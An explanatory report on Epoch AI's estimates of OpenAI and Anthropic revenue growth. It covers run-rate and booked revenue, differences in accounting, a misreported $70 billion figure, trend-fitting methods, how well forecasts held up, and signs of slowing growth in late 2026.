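# Epoch AI's analyses of OpenAI and Anthropic revenue growth

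## What do Epoch AI's revenue figures measure?

Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on artificial intelligence and projects trends from it. It was founded to clarify when and how transformative AI, meaning AI that would reshape society, might arrive, and it began by studying machine learning trends over the previous two decades. Since 2025 it has also tracked the revenue of AI companies, mainly OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's revenue is growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Few companies of their size have ever grown that fast.

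Epoch AI's revenue figures come from a public database that opened on September 30, 2025. *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) lists its contents as revenue, funding, valuations, staff, product usage and spending on compute (the computing power that companies use to develop AI models and run them for customers). The database had 30 revenue records and covered seven companies at launch, and had grown to 74 records and 11 companies by early December 2026.

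Epoch publishes its findings from the database in two formats, which do not carry the same authority. A data insight consists of one chart, one finding and a note on method. The 2025 insight on OpenAI's revenue, for example, came with the statistical procedure, an uncertainty interval, a list of assumptions and the code. Posts in *Gradient Updates*, Epoch's weekly newsletter, are more opinionated. Their numbers may be as good as those in a data insight, but Epoch states that the posts "reflect the views of their authors" and that the institute as a whole does not necessarily endorse them. Much of Epoch's interpretation of the revenue trend appeared in the newsletter, including in the August post *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

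### From press report to data point

The raw material is public: statements by companies and their executives, and reports in established media, which usually rest on insiders or leaked documents. Epoch avoids proprietary databases so that anyone can trace a figure to its source. You, Croxton and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Documentation*, describe how each report becomes a record with two dates, one for the moment the figure describes and one for the publication of the source. Two of the records look like this:

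| Field | OpenAI, 2022 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $28 million | $50 billion |
| Date the figure describes | December 31, 2022 | September 30, 2026 |
| Kind of figure | Revenue for a full year | Run rate |
| Publication date, as entered | August 29, 2023 | September 8, 2026 |
| Kind of source | Media report | Media report |
| Confidence | Likely | Likely |

The September 8 source date in the second record is probably a typo, since a source from that day could not report revenue at the end of the month. The *Financial Times* published the figure on October 8.

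Epoch rates a record "Confident" when it rests on a primary or official source with a specific number, and "Likely" when the source is credible but secondary, such as a news story citing insiders. It has a third label, "Uncertain", for weaker claims. Epoch sometimes scales quarterly revenue up to a year, but leaves full-year figures as they are. On the database's main page, *AI companies*, Epoch warns readers not to treat any individual data point as completely reliable.

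### Run rate and booked revenue

Most of the records are run rates, also called annualized revenue, which scale recent revenue up to a full year. A company that takes in $1 billion in September has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it took in half as much in March. Some reports instead give annual recurring revenue, which leaves out one-off sales. Epoch records both measures and thinks they are probably close for most AI companies.

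Anthropic reportedly uses a variant that multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by use by 13, multiplies monthly subscription income by 12, and adds the two. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes this formula from Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who attributes it to a person familiar with the matter. For example, hypothetical usage sales of $3 billion and subscriptions of $500 million would give 3 × 13 + 0.5 × 12 = $45 billion. Thirteen periods of 28 days make 364 days, so the variant mainly removes the effect of differing month lengths and doesn't make the figure meaningfully larger.

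The main weakness of a run rate is that it treats one month as typical. In a May 2026 post, Willison (2026) repeats an anonymous anecdote from the news site Axios about a company that spent $500 million in one month because it had set no limits on its employees' use of Claude. Multiplied by 12, that month's spending would add $6 billion to Anthropic's run rate. Ed Zitron, a journalist and persistent critic of the AI companies' finances, adds in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At that companies define run rate differently, and that the measure usually ignores departing customers and seasonal swings.

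Booked revenue is what a company records in its accounts for a past period. For a fast-growing company, it is well below the run rate at the end of that period because the company earned less in the early months. OpenAI, for example, booked about $13 billion in 2025, according to audited figures that the *Financial Times* obtained and The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) summarizes. But its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put annualized revenue for 2025 above $20 billion, up from roughly $6 billion a year earlier, Fortune (2026) reported.

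Both numbers can be right, and a little arithmetic shows that they fit together. Suppose revenue grows smoothly by a factor *g* over the year and ends at a run rate *R*. Booked revenue for the year is then

*R* × (1 − 1/*g*) / ln *g*

With threefold growth, the year's revenue comes to 61% of the final run rate, and with tenfold growth it comes to 39%. Growth from $6 billion to $20 billion gives revenue of about $11.6 billion. That is a little under the audited $13 billion, but the inputs are round numbers and growth was surely not perfectly smooth. The result is modest evidence that OpenAI's run rates for 2025 were sound. The *Financial Times* first got the audited figures from Zitron.

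Growth in booked revenue also differs from growth in run rate, because booked revenue growth compares one year's average with the previous year's. Anthropic's run rate rose about ninefold during 2025, from $1 billion to $9 billion. Its booked revenue for the year was 12 times that of 2024, according to a Reuters account of the company's prospectus relayed in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). The booked figure still reflects growth during 2024.

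### Gross and net reporting

The two companies also count revenue differently. Both sell some of their models through cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use Claude, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, which is called gross reporting. OpenAI uses net reporting for certain partner sales, recording only the share it receives. That share was 20 cents on the dollar, according to the people who spoke to Albergotti (2026) for *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it*.

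Accounting rules allow both, depending on whether the lab acts as the principal in the sale, controlling the customer relationship and answering for delivery, or as an agent for someone else. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* quotes the accounting professor Francine McKenna as saying that two companies with the same business model can come to different conclusions. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* reports that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, accused Anthropic in an internal memo of inflating its run rate through its accounting.

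The effect of putting both companies' revenue on the same reporting basis depends on which company's figure is converted. In September 2026 the latest figures were $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, a gap of $25 billion. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net reporting would lower its figure by 6% to 10%. That would put Anthropic at roughly $59 billion to $61 billion and reduce its lead to between $19 billion and $21 billion.

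Converting OpenAI to gross reporting has a much larger effect. If a lab keeps 20 cents of each dollar customers pay, its revenue from such sales is five times as large under gross reporting as under net. Albergotti's source put the addition at up to $8 billion in April 2026. By the end of September, OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion on its own method, and investors estimated it at about $70 billion on Anthropic's. All of these estimates come from unnamed people, some of whom may have an interest in the answer. The estimates all imply that the difference in method makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI, but the size of the effect varies widely among them.

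Differences in how revenue is measured affect growth rates less than revenue levels. If a company's reported revenue is always the same multiple of its revenue on another basis, both give the same growth rate. For example, Anthropic's run rate grew by a factor of 7.2, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion at the end of July 2026. Reducing both figures by 8% doesn't change that factor.

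In practice, the ratio of gross to net revenue changes with the share of cloud sales, but the effect on growth rates seems small. The Information reported in 2024 that 5% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, then $3.4 billion, was its cut of sales on Microsoft's Azure cloud. If that cut was already 20%, gross reporting would have raised the total by a fifth, to about $4.1 billion. Under the investors' estimate for September 2026, it would raise the total by two fifths. Even so, OpenAI's average growth between the two dates is about 3.2× a year on the net basis and 3.4× on the gross basis.

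Mixing the two bases in one series is far worse. From August 2025, when OpenAI's run rate was $13 billion, growth to $50 billion is about 3.2× a year, while growth to $70 billion would be 4.2×. Press reports could lead readers to make that comparison for about a week and a half in the autumn of 2026.

### The $70 billion mistake

On September 29, 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). On October 8, the *Financial Times* put the run rate at almost $50 billion, and the same Axios reporter explained that the higher figure had been an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue for comparison with Anthropic's (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*).

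The source of the number is still unclear, and Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, collects the conflicting accounts. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the figure to investors, while a source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI. The Information traced it to a single investor, who made the estimate after Friar said that the run rate had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September. A 70% increase on the $40 billion reported for mid-August gives $68 billion, so the investor may have started from the wrong base, but none of the accounts includes the calculation.

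The August figure reportedly included revenue from Microsoft's Azure sales that OpenAI had stopped receiving around April, when the two companies changed their agreement. Part of any change between August and September could therefore come from a change in what OpenAI counted.

Epoch AI corrected its database, which now lists $50 billion, and explains in a note why this figure replaces the earlier reports. But the error shows a limit of Epoch's method. Epoch compares several reports to guard against bad ones, which offers little protection if the reports share a source. According to its note, both Axios and the *Financial Times* had reported the $70 billion figure, and both may have relied on the same investor.

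Official statements deserve more trust than leaks. Anthropic itself announced run rates of $14 billion in February 2026, $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May. Willison points out that two of these came with funding rounds, where lying to investors would be securities fraud. This makes invented numbers less likely, but it doesn't rule out a generous definition of run rate, and it doesn't apply to figures that reach the press through unnamed sources. Albergotti warns that leaked numbers "hardly ever match up" with what companies disclose once they go public. Most of OpenAI's recent figures are leaks, so they are currently less reliable than Anthropic's. Anthropic's S-1, the filing that US companies make before selling shares to the public, became available in October 2026 and provides a better check on its figures. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) goes through the accounts.

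### Why only two companies?

Epoch prioritizes what it calls "pure-play" AI companies, whose business is almost entirely AI, so their total revenue is a fair measure of what customers pay for their AI. Measuring this for Google would require separating its AI revenue from advertising and other revenue.

You and Bye put the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026. Every other dedicated model developer they mention, including the Chinese labs and the French company Mistral, was below $1 billion when last reported. They also cite an estimate by the research newsletter Exponential View that the whole generative AI market was about $175 billion as of June 2026, after removing double counting. The two companies' August run rate would be 60% of that. You and Bye describe the market as approaching $200 billion by late August, which would bring the share closer to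 half.

Even this share is rough, because the $105 billion adds Anthropic's gross revenue to OpenAI's net revenue. The total excludes most or all of what customers pay Microsoft for OpenAI's models on Azure, although that money is spent on a frontier lab's models. The rest of the market is also large and could grow at quite a different pace. A tripling of the two companies' revenue is therefore good evidence about the leading labs but weaker evidence about total spending on AI.

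## How does Epoch AI calculate the growth rates, and how accurate were its forecasts?

To calculate a growth rate, Epoch AI assumes that a company's run rate grows by a constant factor each year and finds the factor that best matches the reported figures. In symbols,

*R*(*t*) = *R*₀ × *g*ᵗ

where *R*₀ is the run rate at the start, *t* is the time in years and *g* is the growth factor. OpenAI's run rate was $2 billion at the end of 2023. With *g* = 3.2, the formula gives $12.6 billion 19 months later, close to the $13 billion reported for August 2025.

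Taking logarithms turns this curve into a straight line:

ln *R*(*t*) = ln *R*₀ + *t* × ln *g*

On a logarithmic chart, equal distances represent equal ratios, so a constant growth rate appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means faster growth. The standard method of fitting the line is to minimize the total squared distance from the data points. Because these distances represent ratios, a revenue report that is 10% too high counts as much at $2 billion as at $20 billion.

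### One trend or two?

A single line misleads if growth changed speed partway through. In its 2025 analysis of OpenAI, Epoch AI therefore compared one line with two joined segments of different slopes. Two segments always fit at least as well as one, since they can bend toward the noise, so a closer fit alone doesn't justify them. Epoch made the choice with the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which penalizes extra parameters:

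BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of parameters, *n* is the number of data points and *L* is the likelihood, meaning how probable the data are under the best-fitting version of the model. The model with the lower BIC is preferred. A bend adds two parameters, its date and a second growth rate, so the two-segment model has the lower BIC only if it makes the data more than *n* times as probable as the single line does. With 15 revenue reports, for example, its likelihood would have to be more than 15 times as high.

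For OpenAI, two segments won, with the breakpoint at the end of 2023:

| Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 to December 31, 2023 | 13.8× | 9.5× to 20.0× |
| December 31, 2023 to August 1, 2025 | 3.2× | 3.0× to 3.4× |

Epoch calculated the intervals with a bootstrap, a method for measuring how much a result depends on the particular data points available. It sampled the data at random with replacement, so that some reports appeared more than once and others dropped out, then fitted the growth rate again. Epoch did this 5,000 times, and a 90% interval covers the middle 90% of the results. The analysis calls these ranges prediction intervals, but they describe uncertainty in the growth rate, not in future revenue.

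Epoch concluded that OpenAI was on track to exceed $20 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2025. Five more months of growth at 3.2× a year would take annualized revenue from $13 billion to about $21 billion. Actual annualized revenue was almost exactly that. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, gave "$20B+", and Muppidi, in *OpenAI Tops $25 Billion in Annualized Revenue as Anthropic Narrows Gap*, reported $21.4 billion, citing a person familiar with the figure.

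This was a fairly easy test, though, because the forecast was for only five months ahead, and any growth rate above about 2.8× would have been enough to pass $20 billion.

### When would Anthropic overtake OpenAI?

In February 2026, Emberson and Edelman compared the two companies for Epoch AI. They fitted an exponential trend to each company's figures, starting from the date when that company first reported $1 billion in annualized revenue. They estimated that OpenAI's revenue was growing 3.4× a year (90% interval 3.3× to 3.6×) and Anthropic's 10× a year (8× to 12×). They projected that Anthropic would catch up with OpenAI in August 2026, at about $43 billion in annualized revenue. The 90% interval for that date ran from February 2026 to April 2027.

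Both lines fit the data closely, with an R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of 0.99 for OpenAI and 0.98 for Anthropic. But almost any series that rises steeply and fairly steadily has a high R², and a close fit to past figures is weak evidence that growth will continue at the same rate.

A rough version of the crossing calculation needs only the run rates at the end of 2025, about $20 billion for OpenAI and $9 billion for Anthropic. The two companies draw level when 20 × 3.4ᵗ = 9 × 10ᵗ, which gives

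*t* = ln(20/9) / ln(10/3.4) ≈ 0.74 years

That puts the crossing in late September 2026, at a run rate of almost $50 billion. Epoch's date is slightly earlier because its trend lines are fitted to all the data points and don't necessarily pass through the last one. Epoch's crossing at $43 billion in mid-August implies that the lines stood at about $20 billion for OpenAI and $10 billion for Anthropic at the end of 2025. Anthropic's actual run rate was a little below its trend line, so Epoch's calculation started Anthropic at a slightly higher figure, which made the crossing earlier.

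That shortfall fits with Epoch's evidence that Anthropic's growth may have slowed. When Emberson and Edelman allowed the growth rate to change, they found a breakpoint in July 2025, after which revenue grew only 7× a year. A BIC comparison favored the model with the breakpoint by 7 to 1, which they called "weak evidence" of a slowdown. If the slower trend continued, Anthropic would not overtake OpenAI until December 2026.

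The companies themselves expected much slower growth. Epoch cites investor reporting that OpenAI was budgeting for about 2.2× growth in 2026 and Anthropic was projecting 4× or less. The Information later reported that in mid-December 2025, Anthropic projected $32 billion by the end of 2026 (3.6× growth), with a conservative goal of $28 billion (3.1×). If OpenAI grew 2.2× and Anthropic 4×, the rough formula would put the crossing in May 2027, and slower growth at Anthropic would delay it.

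In the newsletter version of the analysis, Epoch AI called extrapolating recent trends "an aggressive way to forecast revenues", because such fast growth often slows as companies get bigger. One reader commented that Anthropic would probably grow 3× to 5× in 2026 and would be lucky to catch up with OpenAI by the end of the year.

### Anthropic took the lead months early

Anthropic (2026) announced on April 6, 2026 that its run rate had passed $30 billion. It had been $19 billion in early March, according to Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth*. OpenAI's latest known run rate was just over $25 billion at the end of February, and it would have reached about $28 billion by April 6 if it had followed its usual trend. By the reported figures, Anthropic took the lead in March or early April, which was four or five months before Epoch's central estimate but within its interval.

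The exact date when Anthropic passed OpenAI depends on how each company counts sales through cloud partners. In April, Albergotti judged that Anthropic was not quite ahead on a comparable basis, because OpenAI's figure could be up to $8 billion higher under Anthropic's method. By the end of May, that adjustment no longer changed which company was ahead. According to the technology analyst Evans (2026), Anthropic had passed $47 billion, while OpenAI had apparently only recently passed $30 billion.

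Anthropic also had more booked revenue than OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, with $11.6 billion to OpenAI's $6.7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*.

The table below compares each company's reported run rates with projections based on Epoch's growth rates, because the crossing date alone doesn't show which company's trend was wrong. The projections start at the end of 2025, with OpenAI growing 3.4× a year from $20 billion and Anthropic growing 10× a year from $9 billion.

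| Company and date in 2026 | On trend | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of February | $24 billion | over $25 billion |
| OpenAI, mid-August | $43 billion | over $40 billion |
| OpenAI, end of September | $50 billion | almost $50 billion |
| Anthropic, early April | $16 billion | over $30 billion |
| Anthropic, mid-May | $21 billion | over $47 billion |
| Anthropic, end of July | $34 billion | $65 billion |

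OpenAI stayed close to its trend, so the error in the crossing date came almost entirely from underestimating Anthropic's growth. By the end of July, Anthropic's run rate was nearly twice what 10× growth implied and more than twice the $28 billion implied by the 7× trend. Over those seven months, the company grew at an annualized rate of about 30×.

The slowdown that Emberson and Edelman detected may have been real, but it was a poor predictor of growth in the following months. The data up to early 2026 favored a bend by 7 to 1, but by early March Anthropic's revenue was already far above both trends.

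### What the intervals leave out

Anthropic's actual growth was far outside the 8× to 12× interval, although the date when the two companies' revenues crossed fell within Epoch AI's much wider interval for it. Epoch AI says its intervals reflect "the statistical noise in our data" and are not "all-things-considered forecasts" of revenue, so missing the growth rate does not mean that it made a statistical mistake.

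Noise here includes rounded numbers, uncertain dates and differences in what each report counts. A bootstrap captures this noise by resampling past reports, but it can't capture a change in the growth rate that happens after the last report, such as one caused by a new product. For example, one explanation that You and Bye offer for Anthropic's acceleration is that coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own, may have reached a critical level of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

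For OpenAI, the same problem would have led to an overestimate. Extending its 2023 growth of 13.8× from the $2 billion run rate at the end of that year would have given a forecast of about $28 billion for the end of 2024. The 90% interval for the growth rate would have put the range at $19 billion to $40 billion. Friar put the actual figure at $6 billion.

A range that allowed for changes of trend would be much wider, and it would need evidence from outside the series, such as how often growth has sped up or slowed down at other fast-growing companies. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI for December 2026. Her median was $110 billion, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were $60 billion and $300 billion. The top of that range is five times the bottom, even though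 the range covers only the middle 60% of her probability.

### How other forecasters did

Cotra had reason to be cautious, as she wrote that she had "completely bombed" her previous forecast. In December 2024 she predicted about $17 billion for the three companies at the end of 2025, and the outcome was about $30.5 billion.

Most of the other participants in the same survey had done the same. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, recruited mainly through the social media posts and newsletter of the AI Digest, a site about AI progress. Their median forecast was $16 billion. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so they were not AI skeptics as a group. Their median forecasts on most of the AI benchmarks in the survey were fairly accurate.

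Part of the error came from the survey, which gave participants a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on OpenAI's August 2024 revenue. The correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But the main reason for the miss was that revenue grew much faster than participants expected. Many assumed growth of 2× to 3× a year, and even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Some may also have confused annualized revenue with full-year revenue, but Epoch found little sign of this in the 33 explanations participants gave.

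Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low as well. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions, including several on revenue. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. According to Todd (2026), the companies had already reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of extremely rapid AI progress, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

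By contrast, Todd now thinks his own forecast may have been too optimistic. His median for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, although actual revenue could still fall within his interval. To reach the median, revenue would have to more than double in about four months from the $105 billion that You and Bye reported in August.

Simple extrapolation falls between these forecasts. At Epoch's rates of 3.4× for OpenAI and 10× for Anthropic, the two companies would reach a combined $158 billion at the end of 2026, or $131 billion if Anthropic grew 7×. Both totals are well above the superforecasters' $90 billion. Anthropic's internal projection was less accurate than either trend, since the company passed the projected year-end figure of $32 billion by May.

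This is a good result for trend extrapolation, but it rests on little independent evidence. Todd takes the actual revenue from Epoch's database, so any errors there affect his scoring. More importantly, the 2026 forecasts that were too low missed largely because of one event, the surge at Anthropic. If growth had slowed instead, as it did at OpenAI after 2023, the cautious forecasters would have beaten trend extrapolation.

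## Can revenue keep tripling every year?

Technology companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue very rarely double it in a year, let alone triple it. In October 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI searched for precedents among US companies of the past fifty years and found four that had grown from under $1 billion in annual revenue to over $10 billion within three years. OpenAI did the same, growing from $28 million in 2022 to about $13 billion in 2025, so its growth up to that point was extreme but not unique.

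OpenAI's plans had no such precedent. The company was reportedly planning to reach $100 billion in revenue in 2028 or 2029, about three years after reaching $10 billion. Burnham found only seven companies that made that jump within ten years. The fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years, and Google took ten, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws*. Other companies that reached $10 billion quickly, such as the vaccine maker Moderna and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy, have not yet passed $40 billion.

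A company that takes *n* years to grow tenfold multiplies its revenue by 10^(1/*n*) each year, so the comparison looks like this:

| Path from $10 billion to $100 billion | Years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 10 | 1.26× |
| Tesla and Meta | 7 | 1.39× |
| OpenAI's plan | about 3 | 2.2× |
| Tripling every year | 2.1 | 3× |

Even OpenAI's plan, which would have broken the record by four years, assumed much slower growth than Epoch's trend. Google did grow faster when it was smaller. Axios describes its revenue growth from about $400 million in 2002 to $6 billion in 2005 as the previous fastest without acquisitions, which works out to about 2.5× a year.

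Both AI companies have since grown much faster than any of Burnham's seven. Anthropic booked about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 1.7 times as much as OpenAI, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. If its fourth quarter is no worse, Anthropic will book about $50 billion in 2026, up from less than $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second, according to Sacra's company profile, *OpenAI*. Huxiu's ratio implies about $10 billion in the third. At its current run rate, OpenAI would finish the year with about $35 billion. It would then need to grow only 1.7× a year to reach $100 billion in 2028.

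Historical comparisons had already misled skeptics about OpenAI. In April 2025, Battelle Media's *How on earth will OpenAI hit 129 billion in four years* (2025), which mainly compared OpenAI's growth with Google's early growth, called a projection of $129 billion for 2029 "fantasy" because it required revenue to more than double every year for five years. OpenAI then grew about 3.5× in 2025 and is on course for about 2.7× in 2026, after which it would need about 1.5× a year to reach the target. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025) was less dismissive but also expected growth to slow. In May 2025 it predicted that OpenAI would reach a run rate of $39 billion by mid-2027 (80% interval $11 billion to $70 billion), but OpenAI passed $40 billion about a year early.

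Arguments from precedent have held up poorly so far, though the record covers less than two years. They were always strongest for the later years of the projections, when the companies would be much larger.

### One surge or several?

In their August 2026 post, You and Bye considered whether revenue can keep tripling every year. They combined the two companies' revenue because some of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI, which was initially larger.

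| Date | Combined run rate | Annual growth since previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1× |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7× |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5× |

The last growth factor is annualized. The two companies' revenue actually grew 3.5× in less than eight months, so by August it had more than tripled for the year.

Adding the companies together doesn't entirely remove the effect of Anthropic catching up. The growth factor of a total is a weighted average:

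*G* = *s* × *g*ₐ + (1 − *s*) × *g*ₒ

Here *s* is Anthropic's share of the companies' combined revenue at the start of the year, and *g*ₐ and *g*ₒ are the growth factors of Anthropic and OpenAI. Suppose Anthropic always grows 10× a year and OpenAI always 3.4×, as Epoch estimated in February. Anthropic had about a seventh of combined revenue at the start of 2025, which gives combined growth of 4.3×. A year later it had almost a third, which gives 5.4×. So combined growth would have sped up in 2026 even if each company's growth rate had stayed the same. The rest of the increase, from 5.4× to 7.5×, came from Anthropic's surge.

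You and Bye offer two readings of that surge. One is that it may be a temporary rush to adopt coding agents once they became useful enough. Something similar happened with ChatGPT. GPT-3, the model family that preceded it, was a niche product that earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then raised the company's annualized revenue to $1 billion in 2023, before growth slowed at the end of that year.

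Alternatively, there may be more thresholds to come. Two that You and Bye mention are agents that can carry out large projects and AI that automates office work well beyond programming. Each could start a new surge before the last one has faded. Growth over many years often consists of several S-curves, in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. If new curves start often enough, the total can keep growing quickly for a long time.

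Which reading is right depends partly on where the revenue comes from. It can grow through diffusion, as more people and companies adopt existing models, or through technical progress, as better models do work that customers could not buy before. Diffusion usually slows after a few years, but technical progress can keep adding revenue for as long as it continues. You and Bye admit that this last point is trivial, but they see good reasons to expect at least a few more years of progress. The main question is whether each new level of capability starts its own wave of adoption or the market for frontier AI as a whole becomes saturated.

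Revenue figures alone can't separate the effects of progress and diffusion, because the two happen together. In April 2026, Axios reported that more than 1,000 businesses were each spending over $1 million a year on Claude, and that the number had doubled in less than two months. The increase may reflect both diffusion and progress, since it followed the improvement in coding agents and many of those businesses might not have spent that much on an older model.

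A period in which models stopped improving would separate the two effects. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep growing for a while if progress stopped immediately. They also expect that if progress stopped in August 2027, and combined revenue had passed $300 billion a year by then, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. That would require revenue to more than triple through diffusion alone, and they don't explain how they reached this conclusion. They also seem to assume that prices wouldn't fall much. If the leading models stopped improving, cheaper competitors could catch up with them, and customers might use far more AI without paying much more for it.

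### Six years to the size of the world economy

You and Bye also work out where tripling would lead. Starting from $100 billion a year, revenue would be:

| Years of tripling | Annual revenue |
|---|---|
| 1 | $300 billion |
| 2 | $900 billion |
| 3 | $2.7 trillion |
| 4 | $8.1 trillion |
| 5 | $24 trillion |
| 6 | $73 trillion |

This sequence passes the size of the world economy, a little over $100 trillion a year, in the first half of the seventh year. The estimate of "about six years" by You and Bye rounds growth to tenfold every two years, which makes a thousandfold in six. Before then, the leading labs' revenue would match that of the largest technology companies within one to two years, and in less than four it would equal the amount the world economy now grows each year.

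You and Bye call this calculation very naive and "not really a reasonable forecast". One problem is that a dollar of AI sales does not necessarily add a dollar to gross domestic product (GDP), which counts the value each business adds after subtracting what it buys from others. They set aside the relationship between revenue and GDP. A more basic problem is that the revenue data do not show that the trend could continue through such a large increase in scale. Six more years of tripling would multiply revenue by 729, while revenue grew by a factor of 50 from the start of 2024 to August 2026.

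The calculation is more useful for ruling out six years of tripling in an economy that otherwise looks like today's. Either growth slows within that time, or AI will have changed the economy dramatically. You and Bye therefore treat each further year of tripling as evidence for the second possibility, and they count the next one as "one down, five left to go".

### Signs of a slowdown in late 2026

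Growth already showed hints of slowing when You and Bye wrote. In a note to their post, they say the combined run rate rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to about $55 billion at the end of March, a pace of about 11× a year. It then took around four months to nearly double again, to $105 billion, a pace of about 7× a year. Both paces are far above tripling each year, which means doubling every seven and a half months. You and Bye warn against taking these calculations literally, since the dates and amounts are uncertain.

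Booked revenue allows a better test because it covers fixed periods. Anthropic's filing showed that its third-quarter revenue was about 47% higher than in the second quarter, after an increase of about 144% the quarter before. A quarterly growth factor raised to the fourth power gives a yearly one:

| Measure | Change over the period | Growth per year at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first to second quarter | +144% | 35× |
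| Anthropic, second to third quarter | +47% | 4.7× |
| OpenAI, first to second quarter | +18% | 1.9× |
| OpenAI, second to third quarter | nearly +50% | about 5× |
| OpenAI's run rate, end of September to end of November | about 0% | about 1× |

Anthropic's growth therefore slowed sharply, but from a pace that no company could have kept up for long. Its run rate rose from $47 billion in mid-May to $65 billion at the end of July, which also corresponds to about 4.7× a year. Its third-quarter revenue was twelve times the $1.4 billion it booked in the same quarter of 2025, so a year-over-year comparison would hide the slowdown.

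The two companies' combined booked revenue rose from about $10.5 billion in the first quarter to $18.3 billion in the second and $27 billion in the third. Annualized, those increases are about 9× and then 4.7×. Multiplying the third-quarter total by four gives $108 billion a year, very close to You and Bye's August figure of $105 billion.

The worst news for the trend came from OpenAI in December. Its run rate at the end of November was roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier. That was about 20% below internal expectations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. In October, OpenAI had told investors to expect a run rate of $70 billion by the end of the year, according to a Bloomberg report recounted by Dina. Rao (2026), in *OpenAI tries to reassure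 investors with annualized revenue target*, treated the target as an attempt to calm them. A steady climb from $50 billion to $70 billion would have passed $62.5 billion at the end of November. The actual figure was 20% below that, so the two reports are consistent.

Starting from $20 billion, Epoch's trend of 3.4× a year would have taken OpenAI to almost the same number, about $61 billion, by the end of November. Rounding can't explain the gap, because even if "roughly $50 billion" meant $48 billion in September and $52 billion in November, growth would have been only 1.6× a year.

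It is less clear why OpenAI's revenue stalled. The *Journal*'s sources partly blamed the poor reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2. Huxiu reports that GPT-6.2 took 5.9% of API spending (what developers pay to build on AI models), against 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage after its release. But revenue had been flat since the end of September, and GPT-6.2 didn't come out until November 17, so its reception can explain why growth didn't resume in late November but not why it stopped.

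*OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) adds that insiders attributed the plateau to customers not increasing their spending. ChatGPT nevertheless had more than 100 million paying users by early December. OpenAI told Forlini that it was still at a very early stage of realizing the technology's economic potential, and that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter. Nobody disputes that growth was fast in that quarter, so the enterprise figure doesn't address the plateau.

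Competition is another possible cause of the plateau. Forlini describes Anthropic's strong position among business customers and a well-received new model from Google. If customers are moving from OpenAI to its rivals, total spending on frontier AI could still be growing quickly. A revenue slowdown after one company releases a disappointing model is therefore weak evidence that revenue in general depends on progress, because customers may have switched to a better model elsewhere.

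OpenAI's revenue growth has slowed and recovered before. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) said that the company had missed several monthly sales targets as Anthropic gained ground. The second quarter was slow, but revenue rose by nearly half in the third, so it would have been wrong to conclude in June that the trend had ended. Two flat months are a serious departure from tripling, but they are too few to establish a new growth rate.

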